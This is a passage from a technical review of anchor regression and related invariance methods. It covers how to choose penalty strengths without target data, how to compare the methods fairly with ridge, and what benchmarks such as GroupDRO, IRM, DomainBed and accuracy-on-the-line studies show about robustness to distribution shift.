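In their experiments on real data, Schneider and colleagues drew γ uniformly between 1/a and a, with a between 1.125 and 4, which gives an effective γ between 1.00 and 1.35. Neural networks may not follow the formula for the effective γ exactly, but it suggests that any gain comes mainly from the extra variety in the data.

They also compared the method with ridge regression on simulated data with 19 covariates and no shift. Augmentation lowered the test error when there were few observations, but the advantage disappeared as the sample grew. The values of γ ranged from 0.1 to 10, but they were spaced so that the effective γ was only about 0.3. A gain over ridge therefore can't be due to a stronger invariance penalty.

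Weaker shrinkage could explain the ridge result. Copying the data ten times and adding random noise to the outcomes worked about as well for ridge. The copies contain no new information about the coefficients, but if λ stays fixed, they reduce the ridge penalty per observation to a tenth. Retuning λ for each method would test this explanation.

On real data, the baseline was a neural network without augmentation. The table gives root mean squared errors averaged over three runs, from the supplement, *Additional information for Anchor Data Augmentation*:

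| Dataset | Test data | No augmentation | Anchor augmentation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing noise | Same distribution | 2.758 | 2.360 | −14% |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Same distribution | 0.529 | 0.515 | −3% |
| Exchange rates | Later dates | 0.0236 | 0.0209 | −11% |
| Electricity use | Later dates | 0.0582 | 0.0587 | +1% |
| Crime rates | New US states | 0.136 | 0.130 | −4% |
| Video game skill | New leagues | 6.147 | 5.301 | −14% |
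| Rotated clothing images | Colours reversed | 0.1636 | 0.1629 | 0% |

Only the gains for wing noise and video game skill are clearly larger than the variation between runs. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements are marginal on some datasets. For the clothing images, the main paper gives an error of 0.175 with augmentation, which would be worse than the baseline.

They also tuned the learning rate, batch size and training length for their own method but took the baseline's settings from earlier work, which may have favoured augmentation. In their experiment on California house prices, the network without augmentation predicted better once there was enough training data, although they write that they found no case in which augmentation was harmful.

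### Comparison with the conditions for a gain

An invariance penalty should help when future shifts resemble the training shifts but are larger, and when there is enough data to estimate how the residuals vary with the anchor. The table groups the results by where the gain appeared.

| Result | Experiment | Familiar data | Shifted data | Does it fit the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on both | Data augmentation | Up to 14% lower error | Up to 14% lower error, on other datasets | No, because the effective γ is close to 1 |
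| Gain under shift | Intensive care | Not measured | Mostly 1–3% lower squared error at some targets | Yes, especially at the children's hospital |
| Gain under shift | Bike rentals | Slightly worse on easy days | 10% lower error at the 90% quantile | Yes |
| Gain under shift | Taxi trips | Not measured | Lower error in the worst zones than with ordinary anchor regression | Unclear, because the anchor does not mark the pandemic |
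| Gain under shift | Single cells, small sample | Not measured | Lower error than OLS in 77% of environments | Unclear, because the penalty is hard to estimate |
| No overall gain | Single cells, full sample | Not measured | Higher error than OLS in 75% of environments | Yes, because most interventions were on other genes |
| Prediction under shift not tested | Gene expression, light tunnel | – | – | – |

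No single dataset in the table shows a stronger invariance penalty lowering error on both same-distribution and shifted data. The data-augmentation results come closest, but their same-distribution and shifted tests use different datasets.

The intensive-care study fits the conditions best. Cross-validation chose a γ between 1 and 4, in line with the 1.5 expected for a similar new database when there are five in training. The children's hospital differs more from the training databases, and its error fell by the largest percentage. The loss of accuracy on patients like those in training is probably small, because five databases give only four differences in mean residual, and even complete invariance would put four constraints on 100 to 200 coefficients.

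## Choosing the strength of the two penalties without data from the target

In most of the experiments above, increasing γ helps if the value suits the test data, but an analyst has to choose γ and λ before seeing those data. The training data contain a lot of information about the best λ, which mainly controls sampling error. The best γ depends on future shifts, so choosing it always requires an assumption about them.

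### Random folds favour γ = 1

Cross-validation with random folds estimates the error on the training distribution. This error is W + B, where W and B are the mean squares of the parts of the residual that the anchors do not explain and do explain, respectively. OLS minimises this sum, so with enough data cross-validation selects γ = 1, regardless of how much the environments differ or how large future shifts will be. The only exception is when every γ gives the same fit.

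In a small sample, cross-validation with random folds can select a γ other than 1, but this is weak evidence about robustness. The error is almost flat near γ = 1 (in the small system, γ = 2 raises it by only 2%), so the selected value can be due to chance. With a ridge penalty, a larger γ may also lower the error on random folds because it weakens the shrinkage along the anchor's directions.

Scoring the held-out data with the anchor regression objective, W + γB, does not help choose γ. For any fit, this score rises with γ, so this method always selects the smallest candidate.

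### Leaving out whole environments

Suppose the small system describes four equally large hospitals with unlimited patients, two with A = 1 and two with A = −1. The table gives the mean squared error estimated by each kind of fold, and the error of the final model at a new hospital with A = 4:

| γ | Random folds | Environment folds | New hospital, A = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.67** | 4.04 | 10.33 |
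| 2 | 3.75 | **3.94** | 7.50 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 4.12 | 5.33 |
| 16 | 4.59 | 4.56 | **4.78** |

Cross-validation gives γ = 1 with random folds and γ = 2 with environment folds. When the analyst leaves out a hospital with A = 1, the other three have A values of −1, −1 and 1, with a mean of −1/3 and a variance of 8/9. The omitted hospital is 4/3 from that mean. The squared distance, 16/9, is twice the training variance, so the best γ is 2.

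Environment folds therefore estimate the error at another hospital of the same kind. They cannot show that the next hospital will have A = 4, for which the best γ is 16. They also overstate γ slightly, because each fold trains on one fewer environment than the final model. With K environments from one population, the average squared distance of the omitted environment is K/(K − 2) times the average training variance. With five environments, this ratio is 1.67, compared with 1.5 for the final model.

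The bigger problem is noise. Here are three sets of four hospitals, all with mean 0 and variance 1. A model trained on all four hospitals is the same in each case, but the environment folds choose very different values:

| Values of A at the four hospitals | γ chosen |
|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 2.0 |
| −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 2.6 |
| −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | 0.5 |

In the last set, one hospital differs from the other three, which are identical. Only the fold that leaves out the unusual hospital tests a large shift, but γ has no effect on that fit because the three training hospitals are identical. The other folds each test one of the identical hospitals, which favours a small γ. A single unusual environment can therefore lower the chosen γ, even though it is the best evidence that large shifts occur.

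Averaging the errors over the omitted environments also fits poorly with a method that targets the worst case. Bühlmann suggests minimising the worst error instead. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) recommends the same for a related invariance penalty, using separate validation environments if there are any and otherwise leaving out one training environment at a time. Londschien and colleagues use the average because noise levels differ so much between their databases that the largest error need not come from the largest shift.

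### Setting γ from the expected size of shifts

An analyst who can bound the size of future shifts can set γ from that bound instead of estimating it. If future shifts may be up to three times as large as a typical (root-mean-square) training shift, γ should be 3² = 9. This assumes that future shifts have the same shape as the training shifts and that the linear model holds.

The guess can be rough. In the small system, γ = 9 gives an error 3% above the best achievable if the shifts turn out to be twice the training size, and 2% above it if they are four times as large. The error of OLS is 15% and 116% above the best achievable in the same two cases. The excess is larger when γ = 9 is unnecessarily cautious. If the shifts stay at their training size, its error is 19% above that of OLS.

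Unlabelled records from the target can improve the guess. In the small system, raising A by one unit raises the average of X by one unit, so the analyst can compare the new hospital's average X with the spread of averages in training. This comparison does not detect a shift that affects only the outcome.

With 50 patients per hospital, γ must be set to about 10.8 to get an effective value of 9, because of sampling noise. The best γ also depends on the strength of the conventional penalty. Londschien and colleagues say this makes it problematic to set γ from prior knowledge.

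### Minimising a quantile of the error

As the bike-rental example showed, with jointly Gaussian data anchor regression minimises a quantile of the expected squared error given the anchor. The matching γ is the same quantile of a squared standard normal variable, however many anchors there are and without any structural model:

| Quantile of the error given the anchor | γ | Equivalent shift, relative to a typical training shift |
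|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 1.64 |
| 95% | 3.84 | 1.96 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 2.58 |

This approach assumes that future anchor values come from the training distribution, so it protects only the harder cases within that distribution. If future shifts are twice as large, the γ for the 90% quantile becomes 4 × 2.71, or about 10.8.

The values also depend on the Gaussian assumption. In the small system, A is always 1 or −1, so the error is the same at both values of A and OLS minimises every quantile. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against taking γ from the formula and recommend a form of cross-validation. The analyst keeps each anchor level within one fold, computes the chosen quantile of the errors across the omitted levels, and picks the γ with the lowest average quantile.

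Estimating the 90% quantile of the error across environments requires many environments. The two years of bike rentals contain 731 days, so the worst 10% of each of five blocks is about 15 days. With five hospitals, the 90% quantile would essentially be the error at the worst hospital.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off curve

Another option is to plot the total error against the anchor-explained error for every γ and pick a point, as the selection rule in the climate study does. The choice of point determines how much extra total error the analyst accepts to reduce the anchor-explained error. At the anchor regression solution, a small decrease in the anchor-explained error B raises W by γ times as much, so it raises the total error by γ − 1 times as much. With γ = 5, the analyst accepts up to 4 units of extra total error to remove 1 unit of anchor-explained error.

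A limit on the increase in unshifted error is easier to justify than a rate for trading that error against B. In the small system, an analyst willing to accept a 5% higher error on unshifted data can raise γ to about 2.8, which cuts B by 60%. This limits the added error if no shift occurs, but it does not ensure enough protection if one does.

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* uses only one side of this trade-off. It splits the data from two training environments into random folds and chooses the γ with the smallest held-out value of its penalty, the convexified risk difference. The penalty measures how far the coefficients are from those that are stable across the two environments. This method selected γ = 9.2 in a confounded linear example and γ = 1.9 in a nonlinear one, on a scale where γ = 0 is OLS.

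The criterion does not measure prediction error, so with unlimited data it favours the largest γ available, just as random folds with ordinary squared error favour OLS. It did select 30, the top of the grid, in two of the paper's other simulations, although the curve was already nearly flat in at least one of them. A moderate choice such as 1.9 reflects how imprecisely the data determine the stable coefficients, not how large future shifts will be. The criterion also does not limit how much accuracy is lost on familiar data.

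### A small labelled sample from the target

If a few observations from the target have known outcomes, most of these assumptions are unnecessary. Random cross-validation folds work here because all these observations come from the distribution of interest. Londschien and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on local patients to choose γ from 1, 2, 4 and so on, together with how strongly to refit the external model.

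The number of patients needed depends on the shift. Suppose the noise in the small system is Gaussian and the analyst wants to choose between OLS and γ = 5. At t = 4, about five patients are enough for the average difference in squared error to be twice its standard error. At t = 1.8, it takes about 290. With that many patients, the local data may be more useful for refitting the model than for choosing γ.

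Research papers often use target data to select settings. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) picks the model that does best on validation data from the test distribution, and compares this to consulting an oracle. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results from selection with and without target data, but defends using target data as more realistic because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least some. That is reasonable, but the results then describe a setting where target labels are available, and the baseline should be allowed to use those labels too.

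### Why λ needs retuning for every γ

As explained earlier, raising γ at a fixed λ weakens the shrinkage in the directions that the anchor moves.

This alone can look like a benefit of invariance. The table uses the earlier case of a covariate whose explained and unexplained variances are both 1, now with a true coefficient of 1. There is no confounding or shift, and the data are unlimited.

| | Fitted coefficient | Error above the noise |
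|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5, λ = 2 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

With λ fixed at 2, anchor regression cuts the excess error by 75%. Ridge with a smaller λ gives the same fit, so the apparent gain comes entirely from a poorly chosen baseline. A fixed λ can also put anchor regression at a disadvantage. In the earlier example with eleven covariates, the best λ was 1.1 for ridge and 2.6 for anchor regression with γ = 5, so using 1.1 for both would have understated how well the combined penalties could perform.

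Rothenhäusler and colleagues used the same lasso penalty at every γ in their gene-expression analysis, to make the methods comparable. But the same λ can shrink the coefficients by different amounts at different γ. Searching over λ separately for each γ is fairer, on a grid wide enough that the best value is not at its edge.

If the analyst has already fixed γ from domain knowledge, they can choose λ by cross-validation with random folds. The held-out value of W + γB then estimates the worst-case error for that γ, apart from the sampling bias in small environments. The analyst should choose a separate λ for the ridge baseline by the same criterion.

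### Recent tests of environment-based selection

Environment folds resemble the real task more closely than random folds do, but they do not necessarily lead to better choices. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested this for image classifiers, with 64 combinations of ordinary settings such as learning rate, weight decay and dropout for each task.

Zaveri used two datasets to develop a selection rule. The rule keeps the 16 combinations with the best accuracy on random held-out images, then picks the one with the highest average accuracy minus standard deviation across the omitted environments. Zaveri then applied the rule unchanged to two new datasets with 14 test environments in total.

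The rule changed accuracy by an average of +0.10 percentage points (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96) compared with choosing the combination that did best on random held-out images. It did better in five environments and worse in nine. In all 14, the combination it chose had the better score on the omitted training environments, as intended, but that score did not predict which model would do better on the target.

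Zaveri offers several possible reasons without settling on one. The training environments may not differ in the ways that matter for the target, and each inner model trains on one fewer environment than the final model. The results are also noisy, since in 11 of the 14 test environments the better of the two choices changed with the random seed used for training.

These results do not support choosing γ by random folds. A bad learning rate usually harms accuracy on both familiar and new data, so familiar data can reveal it, but raising γ deliberately sacrifices accuracy on familiar data. A better reading of the study is that a few environments may be too few to choose between similar settings.

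Choosing settings without target data may be harder for methods that aim at robustness. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026), selection by accuracy on a held-out training environment missed models that did better on the test environment. This affected every method that tries to correct for differences between environments, but hardly affected the standard method. A comparison of methods can therefore depend as much on the selection rule as on the penalty.

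### A fair comparison with ridge

A fair test needs two layers of splits by environment, one for choosing the settings and one for measuring the error:

1. Set aside one environment as the outer test environment. Keep closely related environments together, such as two databases from the same hospital.
2. In each remaining environment, set aside a random share of the observations. These provide same-distribution held-out data.
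3. Using only the rest, leave out one environment at a time to choose γ and λ for anchor regression, and λ for ridge. Use the same error criterion for both.
4. Refit both models with the chosen settings on all the data from step 3. Measure their errors on the same-distribution data and in the outer test environment.
5. Repeat with every environment, or group of related environments, as the outer test.

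Giving ridge and anchor regression equal tuning effort takes more than trying the same number of candidates for each. Anchor regression includes ridge as a special case, so it has extra chances to reach a lower validation error by luck. The outer test removes this advantage from the reported error. Ridge should also get a second setting to tune, such as a factor that rescales its predictions, to check for the weaker shrinkage suspected in the climate experiments.

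The number of candidates matters for the same reason. *Moment Alignment* tried five random settings per method instead of the recommended 20, because of limited time and computing resources. Such a small search can leave any method far from its best performance. Linear models don't need this restriction, because each fit takes little compute. With nine environments and 450 settings, the protocol requires 9 × 8 × 450 = 32,400 fits per method.

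Reporting the errors on same-distribution data and in new environments shows whether robustness reduced accuracy. If anchor regression has a lower error only in new environments, it has traded same-distribution accuracy for robustness. If both errors are lower, the penalty has reduced sampling error or corrected excessive shrinkage.

For results in new environments, the sample size is the number of environments, not the number of patients. Taking the difference between the two methods' errors in each outer test environment cancels much of the noise they share. One way to test the average difference is to flip the signs of these differences in every possible combination and count how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. With five environments there are only 32 combinations, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.06, even if anchor regression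 has the lower error in all five. With six environments it can be as low as 0.03. These p-values are approximate because the training sets overlap.

If the analyst revises the method after seeing results from the outer environments, those environments no longer provide an independent test. Zaveri avoided this by fixing the selection rule before fitting any model to the last two datasets. For anchor regression, this would mean fixing the anchor, the candidate values of γ and λ, and the selection criterion before opening the data from the final hospitals.

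## Whether the trade-off appears in neural networks

The linear calculations so far mostly assume residuals well above zero. But a large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, even when some of the labels are wrong. Its training residuals are then close to zero in every environment, so a penalty on them has little effect.

In anchor regression, a perfect fit reduces both the anchor-explained and unexplained parts of the error to zero, whatever γ is. A linear model with more covariates than observations can also fit perfectly. For any γ above zero, the transformation used to fit anchor regression is reversible, so the same coefficients fit the original and transformed data perfectly. As the ridge penalty shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches the smallest of these coefficient vectors, which is the same for every γ. The temperature maps of Székely and colleagues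 have 10,368 grid cells, but each training half has only about 8,400 simulated years. The anchor penalty probably had an effect there only because ridge kept the residuals from reaching zero.

Some networks never reach a perfect fit. Londschien's taxi network, for example, probably could not fit six million noisy fares exactly from a few dozen covariates. The problem is more serious in image and text classification, where most research on robust networks has been done.

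### Worst-group training needs ordinary regularisation

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested GroupDRO, which minimises the largest group error, on three classification tasks. Each group combines a label with a misleading attribute:

- In Waterbirds, the network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most training images show them against the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds on land.
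- In CelebA, it classifies hair as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and in only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs does a sentence with such a word follow from the other.

These experiments are also relevant to the anchor penalty, because Londschien proves that in the linear structural model, GroupDRO gives the same fit as CVaR anchor regression with γ = 1 and a small enough α if the noise has the same covariance in every environment.

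The table gives test accuracy in percent, first on average and then in the worst group. Ordinary training minimises the average training error, as OLS does.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, default settings | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 82.5 / 65.7 |
| GroupDRO, default settings | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Ordinary training, strong ridge penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 95.8 / 37.8 | – |
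| GroupDRO, strong ridge penalty | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.5 / 86.7 | – |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 93.8 / 6.7 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 82.8 / 66.0 |
| GroupDRO, stopped early | 93.2 / 86.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

With default settings, ordinary training and GroupDRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. GroupDRO had almost nothing left to improve, and it clearly helped only on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from fitting every example, either by making the ridge penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger or by stopping training early. Ordinary training lost accuracy on the rare groups as a result. With the strong ridge penalty on Waterbirds, its worst-group training accuracy was 36%, compared with 98% for GroupDRO.

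The two penalties therefore work best together here. A strong ridge penalty alone greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but it left training errors that GroupDRO could redistribute among the groups. Compared with the ordinary network that had the highest average accuracy, the best regularised GroupDRO network was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower in average accuracy and 12 to 49 points higher in worst-group accuracy. All the groups were present in training, so these gains apply when the groups' proportions change and may not extend to new environments.

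Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that making a network much larger than it needs to be to fit the training data perfectly can raise the error on minority groups while lowering the average error. A large network can rely on the background and memorise the few exceptions. Giving the exceptions more weight did not solve this, presumably because a training error of zero stays zero under any weight. Discarding part of the majority group solved it, because the exceptions then made up too large a share of the data to memorise easily.

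Theoretical work also supports a trade-off in large models. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) considers images in which the background helps to predict the object. It measures a model's reliance on the background by replacing the object and checking how strongly the output still varies with the original label. The paper proves a trade-off between this reliance and test loss on data from the training distribution for regularised linear regression, and uses the same analysis to quantify reliance in overparameterised nonlinear models.

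### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to keep unstable features out of a network. It treats the network as two parts, a featuriser Φ that turns an image or text into a list of features and a final linear layer β that turns those features into a prediction. It minimises the average error while requiring the same β to be the best final layer in every environment.

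This problem is hard to solve exactly, so in practice researchers replace the condition with a penalty. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the objective as the average over environments of

Rₑ(Φ, β) + λ‖∇_β Rₑ(Φ, β)‖²

where Rₑ is the error in environment e and λ is the strength of the invariance penalty. The gradient ∇_β Rₑ is zero when no small change to the final layer would lower the error in that environment. With squared error, this means that the product of the residual and each feature averages zero there.

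Detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays is an example of a task where IRM should help. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that learned to do this partly by recognising chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If hospitals differ in how often they treat patients before the X-ray, the best weight on the tube differs between hospitals, while the best weight on the lung's appearance may not. IRM should then rely on the lung's appearance and ignore the tube, without anyone specifying which feature is unreliable.

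IRM can fail when there is a hidden confounder. In the small system from the earlier sections, E[X²] is 3 and E[XY] is 5 in both environments. The same OLS coefficient is therefore optimal in both for a model without an intercept. Its IRM penalty is zero, even though OLS has opposite biases in the two environments.

IRM can also fail without a confounder if there are too few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment and d unstable features do not. They prove that in the linear case with unlimited data, and under fairly simple conditions, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, IRM relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one.

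Two unstable features are enough to see why. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and the features have equal noise in every environment:

| | Mean of feature 1 | Mean of feature 2 | Mean of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment 1 | y | 0 | y |
| Training environment 2 | 0 | y | y |
| New environment | −y | −y | −2y |

Neither feature is stable, but their sum predicts the label equally well in both training environments, so it passes IRM's test. In the new environment, its correlation with the label reverses. A third training environment in which both features have mean y would show that the sum is unstable, because its mean there would be 2y. Images can contain far more than two unstable features, and most datasets have only a few environments.

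The result is worse for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a network can almost satisfy the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training distribution, yet behave like an ordinarily trained network when the test environment is different enough. If the unstable correlations reverse in that environment, the network's accuracy is close to zero. This can happen because the data from each environment concentrate in a small region, and the penalty does not restrict what a flexible network does elsewhere. The theorem does not show that training would find such a network, but it removes the guarantee that was the main reason to use IRM.

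Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can miss invariances even in very simple examples, predict worse in new environments than ordinary training, and give very different results on different samples. A perfect fit to the training data is also a problem, because zero residuals make the IRM penalty zero.

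### DomainBed and later benchmarks

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for predicting in new environments, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM and GroupDRO, on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn for testing and tried 20 random settings of every method per test environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

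They chose among the settings in three ways. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on the test environments:

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Best specialised method | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out data from training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Omitted training environments | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
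| Held-out data from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method they tested beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on the four datasets for which their paper lists them. They attribute this to a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning. They do not claim that specialised methods can never help.

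IRM's one large success was on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two colours where the correlation between colour and label reverses between environments. IRM beat ordinary training there by 12 points, but only when the researchers chose its settings with data from the test environment. This fits the earlier result that random folds favour γ = 1, because a network that ignores colour scores lower on data where colour still predicts the label. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points lower than ordinary training, even when its settings were chosen with test data.

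*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many algorithms learn features that are invariant across the training environments but not across unseen ones, which may partly explain IRM's poor results.

Recent comparisons still find little difference between IRM and ordinary training. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) repeated the test on three DomainBed datasets, keeping the pretrained part of the network fixed. IRM and ordinary training both averaged 62.2% on PACS, the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and were within half a point of each other on the other two. The paper's own method improved average accuracy by about 2 to 4 points, more than any method in the original study, but over a weaker baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also retrained the pretrained part, reached 85.7% on PACS with ordinary training. The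 method might not improve a network that is already that accurate.

Even on Colored MNIST, the advantage can be small. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied the number of training images in one version of the task:

| Training images | Ordinary training | IRM | Network that sees no colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

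With five runs per method, IRM's advantage is only about 1.5 to 2 standard errors in each row. More data does not make OLS robust in the small system, but it helped ordinary training a lot here. A likely reason is that a digit's shape almost determines its label, so a network that has learned the shapes gains little from colour.

Much larger gains are possible with data from the target. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used very few unlabelled target images and beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 points on CelebA. Some competing methods did worse than ordinary training, even though they also had target data. This is a different problem from DomainBed's, where nothing about the target is available.

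### Accuracy on the line

If ordinary training does so well in new environments, networks may face no trade-off. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to modern networks, on familiar and shifted data. After a standard transformation of the accuracies, the models fell close to a straight line on most datasets. Accuracy on the familiar data explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data for a re-collected version of the image dataset CIFAR-10, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the regularisation, the training time or the amount of data moved a model along the line but not off it.

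Models were still less accurate on shifted data than on familiar data, but improving their accuracy on familiar data seemed to be the best way to improve it on shifted data. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, where a model looks for tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had between 50% and 95% accuracy at the new one.

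Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined this exception more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained only the final layer of ten pretrained networks, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained final layers in sets of 24, with a penalty that made the layers in each set rely on different features, which gave 24,000 more varied models.

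For nearly every pretrained network, accuracy at the new hospital fell as familiar accuracy rose, at least over part of the range. The varied models made this pattern much clearer. The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse patterns because they compared models this way or discarded every model without the highest familiar accuracy. They also found inverse patterns, some stronger than others, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. They do not estimate how common inverse patterns are.

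A perfect fit to wrong labels can produce the same reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of site was correlated with the region, and added random label noise to half the training images. Among the networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. The relationship was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when the networks stopped short of a perfect fit. A network has to use irrelevant features to memorise a wrong label, and a shift in many such features can add up to a large error. More training data made the problem worse because it contained more wrong labels to memorise.

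Besides leaving errors for a robustness method to redistribute, ordinary regularisation therefore helps by limiting how much a network memorises.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Varying how much a model relies on an unstable feature reproduces both patterns. As in the simulation by Machlanski and colleagues, the feature's effect is 1 in training and s in the shifted data. If the feature has variance 1 and is independent of the others, a model that gives it a weight of r and gets everything else right has an error above the noise of (1 − r)² on familiar data and (s − r)² on shifted data:

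| Weight r | Familiar data | Shifted data, s = 0.9 | Shifted data, s = 0.5 | Shifted data, s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

A larger weight always improves the fit on familiar data, but it improves the fit on shifted data only until r reaches s. With s = 0.9, both errors fall for almost the whole increase in weight, which looks like accuracy on the line. With s = 0.5, the error on shifted data first falls and then rises, similar to what Teney and colleagues observed on Camelyon17. If the correlation reverses, any reliance on the feature increases the error on shifted data.

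A trade-off therefore appears when the unstable correlations become much weaker or reverse. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* proposes nearly the same condition for a useful test of causal methods, which is that non-causal correlations must reverse or become much noisier in the shifted data. The mix of shifts in DomainBed is consistent with this. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes shifts that introduce new kinds of data, such as sketches after photographs, from shifts that change correlations, as in Colored MNIST. IRM's one large gain came from a shift that changed correlations.

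The result also depends on which models one compares. In the small system, the analyst can add Z, the noisy measurement of the hidden confounder, or can make the fit invariant. The table gives the mean squared error:

| | Training distribution | Shift of t = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| OLS, X only | 3.67 | 10.33 |
| OLS, X and Z | 2.60 | 5.00 |
| Fully invariant, X only | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Fully invariant, X and Z | 3.00 | 3.00 |

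Adding Z lowers both errors, whichever method the analyst uses. With or without Z, making the fit invariant raises the first error and lowers the second. A study that compares OLS models with better and worse covariates would find accuracy on the line and could miss the trade-off that remains for each set of covariates. Miller and colleagues compared models that differ greatly in quality, so the line they found does not rule out a trade-off for the best models.

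Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most of the leading benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to unstable correlations, because accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data have a strong positive correlation on them. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on unstable correlations, and prove that the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. On this view, DomainBed's result is little evidence about whether IRM or GroupDRO would help when a correlation reverses. Their later abstract with the same title recommends building benchmarks from natural interventions such as a pandemic.

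Their argument about what the benchmarks can test is convincing, but it does not show that harmful shifts are common in practice. If a benchmark samples the hospitals or cameras where a model will be used, and it shows accuracy on the line, then ordinary training may be the right choice for that use. Discarding every such benchmark would leave only those on which robust methods could outperform ordinary training.

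In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the shifted data in benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. They found coherent subsets that sometimes made up more than half of the shifted data, so an average over all the shifted data can hide a trade-off that affects many cases. But such a subset does not by itself prove that a shift is harmful, since Teney and colleagues cite an earlier study that found one for the image dataset CIFAR-10.

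### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Most recent systems are networks pretrained on a large, varied dataset and then fine-tuned on a smaller one for a particular task. Fine-tuning can remove some of the robustness gained in pretraining. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained networks, early in fine-tuning, were more accurate on shifted data than their accuracy on familiar data would usually predict. This advantage was gone by the end of fine-tuning.

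A simple remedy is to average the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) did this with networks that match images to text, and improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted images. Averaging keeps the new model close to the old one, as does refitting an external hospital model with a penalty on its distance from the original. The gain on both kinds of data is consistent with the trade-off because pretraining supplies information that the fine-tuning data lack, much as Z does in the small system.

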